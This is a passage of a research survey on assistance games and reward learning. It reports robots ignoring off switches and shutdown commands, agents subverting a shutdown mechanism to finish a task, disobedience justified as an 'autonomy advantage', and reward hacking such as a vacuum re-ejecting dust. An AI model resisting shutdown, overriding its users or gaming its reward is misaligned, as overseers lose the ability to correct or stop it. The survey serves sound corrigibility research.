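The second term is the robot's expected loss if the human overrode its best guess at random. The first term is the benefit of her choices depending on how good the action is. π′(U) measures how much more likely she is to allow the action when it is slightly better, so this term is large when the robot is uncertain and she responds to the action's value. For a perfectly rational human and a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the example, the first term is about 3.8 and the second about 0.8, so deferring gains about 3.

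A designer can make a robot more willing to defer by making it more uncertain about what its customer wants, but too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a version of the game in which a designer builds robots for customers with different preferences, and each robot gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. The robots produced the most value when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Beyond that point, more uncertainty made them worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from, which suggests the problem may be worse for complex systems.

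### When a robot should disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, replaced the single decision with a long series of orders. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as how clean it leaves the kitchen and how much noise it makes. She knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her orders. Milli and colleagues defined two measures:

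- Obedience is the probability that the robot does what she ordered.
- Autonomy advantage is the average reward from what the robot does minus the average reward from what she ordered.

A robot must sometimes disobey its human to outperform her. Whenever it obeys, it takes the action she ordered, so the difference in reward between its action and her order is zero. A robot that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero, and any positive advantage must come from rounds in which it disobeyed.

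Milli and colleagues also proved that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage over one that always obeys, because it chooses the action with the highest expected reward given all the human's orders so far, and the action she ordered is always one of its options. This robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational.

The house with two dirty rooms shows how disobedience can help. Suppose the resident always prefers the same room, and cleaning it is worth 10 to her while cleaning the other is worth nothing. She orders the right room 80% of the time, and the robot starts with no idea which room she prefers. She orders the kitchen three days in a row and then the bedroom. Each order makes the room she names four times as likely relative to the other, so after four days the odds are 16 to 1 for the kitchen, and the robot cleans it despite her latest order. A robot that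 always obeyed would keep averaging 8 a day, while this one's average approaches 10.

In the long run, this robot obeys only the 80% of her orders that are right. Milli and colleagues proved more generally that as the robot learns the true weights, its advantage approaches the maximum and its obedience falls to the rate at which her orders are best. A less rational human leaves the robot more room to improve on her orders, but the robot takes longer to learn from her.

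This assumes that the robot has the right model of her preferences. If she ordered the bedroom on the fourth day because a guest was coming, and the robot's model didn't account for guests, the robot would treat a sensible order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues examined this problem with simulated humans and robots, using 10 possible actions and a reward with 10 features.

Calculating the best robot's actions can be very slow, so the researchers simulated a simpler robot that assumes whichever weights make the human's orders so far most likely. This robot obeys the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would, so it gives the human the benefit of the doubt early on. It also makes the same choices if it misjudges how error-prone the human is, because that mistake multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.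 The theoretically best robot has neither property.

Being wrong about the features was more serious. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and their advantage could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than they would have with the right model but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. This is probably because extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order, and it can later learn that they don't matter. A robot that lacks a relevant feature can't learn about it, however many orders it gets. Milli and colleagues concluded that it is far better to include too many features than too few.

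They also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing a feature. Suppose the model's only feature is how much floor gets cleaned, and the robot can clean none of the bedroom, half of it or all of it. If the feature has a positive weight, cleaning all of it is best, and if the weight is negative, cleaning none is best. The resident orders the robot to clean half because a baby is asleep at the other end. No weight makes half the single best option, so the robot won't obey, but it can detect that its model doesn't explain the order.

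In the proposed check, the robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it also works out whether it would have chosen to obey if that order had been the first. A robot with the right model should almost always choose to obey a first order. If the robot would have disobeyed too often, it concludes that its model is missing something and obeys all later orders too. With a trial period of 10 orders, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

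The simulations had no human participants, and the simulated human made random errors of the kind the robot expected. They therefore tested mistakes about what people want but not mistakes about how people behave, and Milli and colleagues acknowledged that real people don't fit the model. They recommended that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now. Russell later concluded that economic pressure for efficiency tends to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

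The obedience paper counts as formal work, but about half of it covers what happens when the assumptions behind its proofs are wrong, so it fits poorly with theoretical work limited to ideal agents.

### Carey's sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that a robot can be uncertain about human preferences and still ignore an off switch. His research, which MIRI supported, extended Milli and colleagues' model to allow for a programming error in the robot's reward formula.

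In his first game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and gave the robot the formula 2 + 52θ. Under the faulty formula, the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about θ.

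In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. If she tells the faulty robot to shut down after it has started on the risky path, it still expects to earn 2 or 54 by continuing and 0 by stopping. As the theory recommends, it is uncertain about θ and treats her orders as evidence about it. But the error is in the sign, and the robot assigns no probability to the sign being wrong.

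Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to obey a shutdown command. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores her. This strategy earns 1 in the 90% of games where the robot works and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the hard-coding fails if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works.

He tried two repairs. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the correctly programmed version shut down too, so the human gains nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing makes the outcome depend on trivial details. If avoiding the switch would slightly reduce the robot's reward, it accepts shutdown. If avoiding the switch would slightly increase its reward, for instance by letting it use the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch and the human can lose 50 again.

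Carey also showed how a robot could pass the check that Milli and colleagues had proposed and still act badly. Suppose the robot can't tell a better action from a worse one, and does the worse one whenever it tries to do either. During the trial period, the human's orders all look the same to the robot, so it predicts them perfectly. It then starts acting for itself and always does the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, it ignores every shutdown command from then on.

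Carey's alternative was a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the robot contained serious errors. The robot would also need no incentive to remove the module. Carey thought such a system could probably be described within the CIRL framework, so he was criticizing the reliance on uncertainty rather than the whole approach.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, considered misspecification a real problem but pointed out that every method can fail if implemented wrongly. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants an absolute guarantee, but it is less convincing against Carey. An off switch is there for cases in which something else has already gone wrong, so it should depend on as few other parts of the system as possible.

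CHAI accepted the main point. In its 2020 progress report, Russell described the off-switch result as a partial solution, because a robot with a wrong prior can mistakenly conclude that it knows human preferences perfectly and still resist being shut down. ARCHES also cites Carey on this point. In the example with +10 and −10, suppose the action is good 60% of the time but the robot is 99% sure that it is good. If the human errs 2% of the time, the robot acts without deferring to her and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have gotten it 5.8. Russell still thought the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and had made it easier to discuss which assumptions fail.

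### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raised an objection that applies even without a programming error. The robot defers because the human knows something about its goal that it doesn't. But it might do even better by observing her to learn what she knows and then deciding for itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has "fully updated" and no longer has a reason to defer.

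*The Off-Switch Game* anticipates part of this. In the game, the robot learns about U only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed this as an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn more and then decide whether to act. The falling obedience in Milli and colleagues' theorem is closely related. As their robot learns, it goes from following most orders to following only those that match what it would have done anyway.

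A defender of assistance games can reply that this does no harm if the robot has learned what the human really wants, because it will then disobey only when obeying would be worse by her own standards. Milli and colleagues counted disobedience as an advantage for this reason. The robot can also have a reason to defer after learning her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that even a robot that knows her preferences perfectly may not know some fact about the world that she does, and so may choose something she knows to be disastrous.

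The reply fails if the truth isn't among the possibilities the robot considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is uncertain only about which color that is. It might well consult people about the color, but nothing they told it would make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

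The question is therefore whether designers can give a machine a range of possibilities wide enough to include what people really want. Carey doubted it, because reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is computationally intractable, so real systems need approximations, and any of these could leave out something important. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with too many features did well, which gives some support to the other side, but those robots had all the true features. Nobody knows how to check whether a robot has all the features that matter to human values, so the objection still stands against the claim that uncertainty alone keeps a robot correctable.

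### Later versions of the game

Other researchers tested how much the result depends on its assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the bell curve and the specific model of human error. They showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, so the calculation works for other kinds of belief and mistake. The basic trade-off remained, because a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain asks too often to be much use.

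Freedman and Gleave questioned the assumptions that the game happens only once, that the human is rational, and that asking her has no drawback. They found that small changes to these assumptions could make the robot incorrigible. In the example, deferring to a rational human gains 4, so the robot acts without asking if asking would lose more than 4, perhaps by interrupting her work. Freedman and Gleave suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since some of the resulting behavior was close to corrigible and might still prevent the worst outcomes.

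The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. They were a group at CHAI that included Russell. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has some code to do the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. She doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

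| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. With version 1.0, running it has an average payoff of −1, so the user says no. With version 2.0, the average is +2, so she says yes. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

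The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then contributes payoffs of 3 and −1. For modern code, the user says no with version 1.0 and yes with version 2.0, which contributes 0 and 5. The average is 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant should therefore bypass the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they have exactly the same goal.

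Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. However, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In another variant of the example, the user knows only the first digit of her version number, and the assistant always asks. If she learns the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also make it defer less often.

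Garber and colleagues argued that these results may not be harmless. The assistant avoids shutdown only when doing so increases the payoff it shares with the user, but that payoff may not include everything the user cares about. They left open how often such cases arise in practice. Their game still has a single round, a rational human and feedback that carries no penalty, so deference can fail even under conditions that otherwise favor it.

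*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two philosophical objections. First, an AI might not value learning. The theorem about free information applies to agents that maximize expected value, and an agent that follows a different decision rule might prefer not to have the information. Second, even an AI that values learning might not learn our actual preferences. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, for instance, a robot running ordinary IRL can't be sure from the person's block which shape she wants.

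*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) on balance supports the original argument. In this version, the human communicates a preference and the robot uses machine learning to estimate her utilities. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. If she is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities, and even that may not be enough, as the example of the toddler in the car shows.

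Some researchers have looked for other reasons for a machine to defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and drops the robot's built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. The AI learns from its rewards when to ask and when to act alone. This may suit current training methods better, but the AI's willingness to defer depends on whether the rewards were right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses another approach, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that interruptions need not distort what some learning algorithms learn, though this guarantee holds only in the limit of long training.

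*The shutdown problem* (2024) gives a more general negative result. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even if they lose something by doing so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) changes how the off-switch game represents values. Incomplete preferences allow for options that a person can't rank, and non-Archimedean utilities allow one value to outweigh any amount of another.

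The same paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which AI models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The result is evidence that the problem Omohundro described can occur in real systems. The experiment doesn't test the solution Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, because the models weren't designed to play an assistance game.

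## Inferring what people want from flawed or indirect evidence, 2017–2019

In the work on assistance games and obedience, a robot that was uncertain about what people want learned from what a person did or ordered. CHAI researchers also developed methods for learning from two less obvious kinds of evidence: a reward function that its designer got partly wrong, and the state in which people have left their surroundings.

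### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) distinguished the *proxy reward function*, which a designer writes down, from the true one, which describes what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot behaves well on maps with only dirt and grass. But Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and the robot drives straight through any lava in its way.

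The lava is an example of a *negative side effect*, harm that follows from something the reward function leaves out. The paper also covers *reward hacking*, where an agent collects points without doing what the points were meant to encourage. For instance, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust might eject the dust to collect it again.

In inverse reward design (IRD), the robot treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the complete definition of its task, as a standard-model robot would. That evidence is good only for the conditions the designer had in mind. Alice's choice shows that her reward function leads to good behavior on maps of dirt and grass. A reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behavior on those maps, so the robot can learn nothing about lava from her choice.

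The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here w* is the list of weights in the true reward function, w̃ is the list in the proxy, and M̃ is the training environment the designer had in mind. φ̃ describes the robot's average behavior there when it follows the proxy, such as how many squares of dirt and grass it crosses. The product w*·φ̃ is therefore the true reward the robot earns in training by following the proxy. Under the formula, Alice is Boltzmann-rational in choosing a proxy, and β is her reliability.

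Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward function w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy. The normalizing term Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ is the behavior each proxy would produce.

A small example shows why the formula needs Z. Suppose Alice can write only two proxies, one sending the robot along a dirt path and the other across grass, and she writes the first. Under hypothesis A, the dirt path is worth 1 to her and the grass is worth 0. Under hypothesis B, both are worth 10. With β = 1 and no normalizing term, B would score e¹⁰ and A only e¹, even though Alice would have no reason to prefer dirt under B. Dividing by Z gives A a likelihood of e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73, and B a likelihood of 0.5, so her choice correctly counts in favor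 of A.

With real reward functions, Z is very hard to compute because Alice could have written infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a separate planning problem to find the behavior each one produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the infinite set with a random sample of proxies, plus the candidate w itself. The other adds up the rewards of all possible paths through the training environment instead of summing over all possible proxies. This second approximation gives the same answer as a standard form of IRL in which the robot treats the proxy's behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the robot assumes she is better at writing reward functions.

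### Planning for the worst case

Suppose that Alice's proxy subtracts 1 point for each square of dirt and gives lava a weight of zero. On the new map, the direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses nine squares of dirt. The direct route scores −4 and the detour scores −9, so a robot that takes the proxy literally drives through the lava.

An IRD robot might start with three equally likely weights for lava, −20, 0 and +20. Training included no lava, so all three fit Alice's proxy equally well and remain equally likely. Despite this uncertainty, a robot that maximizes expected reward still scores the direct route at −4 and takes it, because the three weights average zero.

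Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of likely reward functions, finds each path's lowest score under any of them, and chooses the path for which that score is highest. In the example, the direct route could score as low as −24 while the detour always scores −9, so the robot takes the detour.

Worst-case planning has a technical problem because the robot's choice depends on where the zero point for reward is set. Suppose route A earns 5 and route B earns 3 under one possible reward function, while A earns 1 and B earns 2 under another. The worst cases are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot chooses B. If it instead measures rewards relative to A's, then A always earns 0 and B earns −2 or +1, so it chooses A. The robot therefore needs a reference point, and of the three tested, the average behavior from training worked best.

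They also got much better results when the robot took the worst case separately at every step than when it did so once for a whole path. They attribute this to the robot having only a limited sample of reward functions, so that for a whole path, a single function has to give a low reward to every dangerous terrain. When the robot takes the worst case step by step, a different function can give the low reward for each terrain.

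### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and they compared IRD, using each of the two approximations, with a robot that took the proxy literally. There were four conditions:

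- For side effects, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training.
- For reward hacking, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- For raw observations, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 noisy numbers for each square. The designer fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares.
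- For classifier features, the robot first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, and the designer attached the rewards to those labels.

In the last two conditions, the target was worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2.

IRD reduced both side effects and reward hacking, though the paper gives the rates only in bar charts. With conflicting sensors, for example, the robot went to a target that both sensors recognized. Results with raw observations followed nearly the same pattern as in the first two conditions, although nobody had told the robot that lava exists. The classifier condition was much harder for every method. A classifier with no label for lava must give it another label, and if it labels even one lava square as a target, a robot that follows its reward function literally has a reason to go there.

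These results support the central idea, but only in a simple simulation. No person wrote a reward function for the experiment, and the model assumes that designers make random errors, although real designers may repeat the same mistake. CHAI researchers later tried to learn people's systematic errors with neural networks. The robot's caution also has a drawback, because it avoids everything unfamiliar and would take the detour even if the new square were a pot of gold.

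### Asking the designer better questions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot would eventually use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues worked out how to choose those questions.

Their example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She starts by penalizing only price, sees the program choose a $6 flight with a layover over a $7 nonstop, and adds a penalty for layovers. The program now picks the $7 flight, so she stops. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and none of her tests exposed the omission. Ordinary IRD can't infer this missing preference, since it learns from her final reward function only that the $7 flight is best.

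The solution is to ask her about options that aren't the best. The program offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would result in a $6 overnight flight and the other in an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the daytime flight, so the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of three reward functions can give only three different answers, but if she compares them two at a time, she can reveal any of six complete rankings.

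The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward function were known. Subtracting the second term screens out questions that Alice would answer at random regardless of what she wanted. Her answer to such a question is hard to predict but gives no information about her preferences, so the two terms are equal and the expected gain is zero. Short questions also make the normalizing term Z easy to compute, because it then covers only the few reward functions on offer.

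Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flights with 20 features and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects that a robot should approach or avoid. They asked a simulated designer 20 questions and measured the program's regret in 100 new environments. After as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, regret was lower than with ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions for information gain improved the results considerably. Larger questions did better at first, but smaller ones eventually led to much lower regret.

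Another type of question lets Alice adjust the weight of one feature while the program holds the others fixed. This worked even when the true reward function was more complex than anything in the questions. The program used her adjustments to linear weights to infer a quadratic reward function with hundreds of interactions between features.

In one version of this test, the true reward function was not among those the program considered, because the program wrongly assumed it was linear. After the questions, the program was confident in its conclusions, but its regret in new environments was high. This is a serious problem for worst-case planning, which makes a robot cautious only where its possible reward functions disagree. If they are all wrong in the same way, the robot has no reason to be careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had similarly warned that if the robot in Lavaland saw each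 terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward function would describe what Alice wants, and they would not expect IRD to work. The simulated robots in the obedience study also disobeyed too often when their models lacked relevant features.

In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments, the simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the program assumed, so the results don't show how the program would cope with a real person. The program also can't use its questions to learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If the training map has no lava, no choice between behaviors on that map involves lava.

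### One environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, used the same model to make reward functions easier to design. Engineers usually look for one reward function that works in all their test environments, but they have to keep revising it because a change that fixes the behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and had the computer combine them.

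Suppose a designer tunes the robot on a map of dirt and grass and gives grass a weight of −3. On another map, with grass and gravel, she gives grass −10. The two weights conflict if they define what she wants, but not if they are evidence about it. Perhaps her weights on the first map imply only that grass is at least twice as bad as dirt, and those on the second that gravel is at least three times as bad as grass. Then gravel is at least six times as bad as dirt, although she never compared them. The method multiplies the IRD likelihoods from all the environments, so it favors true reward functions that explain all her choices.

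This time people wrote the reward functions, using sliders to set the weights. Thirty participants recruited online did this for five grid maps, both separately and all together, and another 60 did it for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants tried to reproduce the path that a hidden reward function produced, rather than choosing their own goal, so the researchers could score the results against a known reward function.

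Averaged over the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time, led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and was rated 84.6% higher for ease of use. In the grid study, the average rating was 5.49 for the separate method and 2.35 for the usual one. Participants in that study all used the separate method first, so practice should have favored the usual method. The arm study varied the order and found the same advantages.

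The grid study also tested IRD on reward functions that people wrote. When Ratner and colleagues treated each participant's single, all-purpose reward function as evidence instead of following it literally, regret fell but was still significantly higher than with separate design.

Three more experiments, with 80 participants each, tested the limits of the method. On average across them, separate design took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. The two methods performed about the same with two terrains per map, because both were easy, and with all five, because each map was as complicated as the whole problem. The time savings were significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower for every number of maps.

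This is the best evidence from human participants for the approach, though copying a path on a screen is easier than deciding what a good path is, as engineers must. Caution is still needed with the combined reward function. Ratner and colleagues had the robot plan with the average of the likely reward functions, and a robot that plans this way drives through the lava in the lava example. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan worked on both this empirical study and the formal work in *Inverse Reward Design*.

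### What an unbroken vase reveals

When designers write a reward function, they specify what a robot should do but usually omit most of what it shouldn't do. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the robot's environment already contains much of this missing information, because people have been acting in it for some time and its current state reflects what they want.

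Suppose Alice has crossed a room ten times and a vase stands on one of two equally short routes. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have taken that route about half the time, and the chance of the vase surviving all ten crossings would be 1 in 1,024. If she did care, it would almost certainly have survived. So an intact vase is strong evidence that she wants it intact. If the vase stood in a corner where she never walks, it would have survived either way, and the robot would learn nothing from finding it intact.

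The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), makes the same calculation for a whole room. It looks for the weights θ that make the observed state s₀ most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum covers every sequence τ of states and actions by which Alice could have reached s₀. RLSP assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and that the robot knows how actions change the room. It starts with a guess for θ and calculates how likely each possible past is under that guess. It then finds how ordinary IRL would adjust θ after observing each one, and averages these adjustments, giving more weight to likelier pasts. It repeats this until θ stops changing. In a small grid, the calculation can share work between overlapping pasts instead of listing them one by one.

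The robot then adds the inferred weights to the ones in its instructions. Shah and colleagues built small grid environments in which the instructions leave something out, and compared a robot using RLSP with three others. One followed the instructions literally. Another also lost points for any difference from the initial state. A third used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

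| Environment | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
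| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the vase room, the robot has to reach a purple door without breaking the vase. The next room adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot that loses points for any change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stops moving. RLSP doesn't break the train, because the train's position isn't evidence of what Alice wants.

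The apple environment has no instructions. The robot sees trees and a basket with two apples, and it knows that the basket used to be empty. RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and picks more. In the battery environment, the train stops unless someone replaces its battery. The train is still running, and one of the two spare batteries is gone. The easy instructions mention the train, but the hard ones mention only the door. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, so the robot delivers the last battery. It also infers that she dislikes having spare batteries around, because this explains the missing battery almost as well.

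The far-away vase is the corner case from the example above. Alice's route never went near the vase, so when the robot knew where she had started, RLSP gave the vase a weight close to zero and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. When the robot considered every starting point equally likely, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided breaking it.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little about her. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has stayed intact longer is stronger evidence that she avoids breaking it. But it gets worse at finding tasks, because if Alice had picked only two apples in 100 steps, she couldn't have wanted apples very much. With either mistake, performance at worst fell to about the level of following the instructions alone.

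These environments demonstrate how the idea works, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work in a home. Shah and colleagues chose the earlier and present states of each room and gave the robot the relevant features and the rules of the environment. A real room may also be in a state that nobody wants. If it is messy because the owner has been too busy to clean, the robot could conclude that he likes it that way. RLSP also can't infer that people want things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. The preferences it infers usually favor leaving things as they are, so they may conflict with the robot's instructions, since someone who gives a robot a task wants something to change.

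### Beyond small grids

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) adapted RLSP to simulated bodies that move continuously, where nobody can enumerate all the possible pasts. The resulting algorithm, Deep RLSP, uses neural networks to predict which action probably led to the present state and which state came before that action. It repeats these predictions to simulate a short past, then simulates forward from there using its current estimate of the reward. If the two simulations differ, it adjusts the estimate. For instance, if a vase is intact in the backward simulation but breaks in the forward one, the algorithm raises the reward for intact vases. Another network learns the features, so people no longer have to write them by hand.

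To test the method, Lindner and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward function, took a few snapshots of it in action, and gave Deep RLSP only the snapshots. They compared it with a simple method that rewards states resembling the average snapshot and ignores the past, and with GAIL, an existing imitation method that also saw the agent's actions. These are the average scores with ten snapshots:

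| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Averaging | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopping, run ends after a fall | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopping, falls only lose points | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful in most of the tasks, but the averaging method beat it at running backward and did slightly better at hopping. A single snapshot of a running cheetah apparently reveals most of the task, so reconstructing the past adds little. Reconstructing the past helped more with unusual skills. From a single snapshot, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, although it sometimes fell over, while the averaging method produced nothing like the original skill. For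 a jumping skill, Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots. These skills had no true reward function to score them against, so the researchers judged them by watching videos.

The results show that the method can work outside a grid, but it required considerable computation, and Lindner and colleagues found its backward models "quite hard to train". The results don't show that the method can recover human preferences from a human environment. The snapshots came from an agent that had optimized a single reward function, as the theory assumes, whereas several people with different wishes usually share a real room.

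IRD is hard to apply to large learned systems for a different reason. To judge how well a possible reward function explains the designer's choice, the robot has to know how it would behave under the alternatives. In a grid, this is quick to calculate. Mindermann and colleagues reduced the work by computing the behavior for a pool of 100 reward functions in advance, but with a large neural network, this could still require 100 training runs. They saw no conceptual difficulty in moving to realistic environments. They may be right, but neither their experiments nor Lavaland tested this.

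Some later work continued the method. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents IRD as a way to reduce reward hacking and suggests better techniques for explaining a system's uncertainty to its user. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines active questions with cautious planning. There is less sign of the method in recent research. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) cites the original paper, alongside work in which language models write reward functions, but a citation is weak evidence that anyone still uses the method. Reward functions written by language models can have the original problem too, since they can also omit a hazard such as lava.

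## Experiments with robots and people, 2016–2019

Most of the experiments described so far used a program in place of a human. Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley also studied real people, who drove alongside simulated cars, compared robot motions and pushed a robot arm while it moved.

### Cars that change how people drive

Most autonomous cars predict where other drivers will go and plan to stay out of their way. This is physically safe, but it makes a car defensive and hard to understand. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues instead had a car account for how its own actions would affect other drivers.

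They first used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate a driver's reward function, R_H. The car then assumes that the driver will make whichever response u_H is best for her, given the car's own plan u_R:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(u_R, u_H)

Finally, the car chooses the plan that maximizes its own reward, R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)). *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game.

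Suppose a self-driving car gets 10 points for merging ahead of a driver, 4 for merging behind her, and −100 for a collision. The driver loses 2 points if she brakes and 100 if they collide. If the car is programmed to assume she will hold her speed, it merges behind her, because merging ahead would cause a crash. If it instead computes her best response, it predicts that she will brake, so it merges ahead.

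The planner also produced behaviors that nobody had programmed. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and it backed up slightly at an intersection to get the driver to go first. A user study with a driving simulator suggested that the car could get people to respond as planned.

A car that relies on people to brake has to be right about what they will do almost every time. In the example, if the driver fails to brake with probability p, merging ahead is worth 10 − 110p on average, which is more than 4 only if p is below about 5.5%. A small user study can't show that p is that low. Even if all 12 drivers in a study braked, the true share who wouldn't could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take 54 drivers, all braking, to bring that limit below 5.5%.

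One remedy is for the car to find out about the driver first. In a companion paper presented in October 2016, Sadigh and colleagues rewarded the car at each step for

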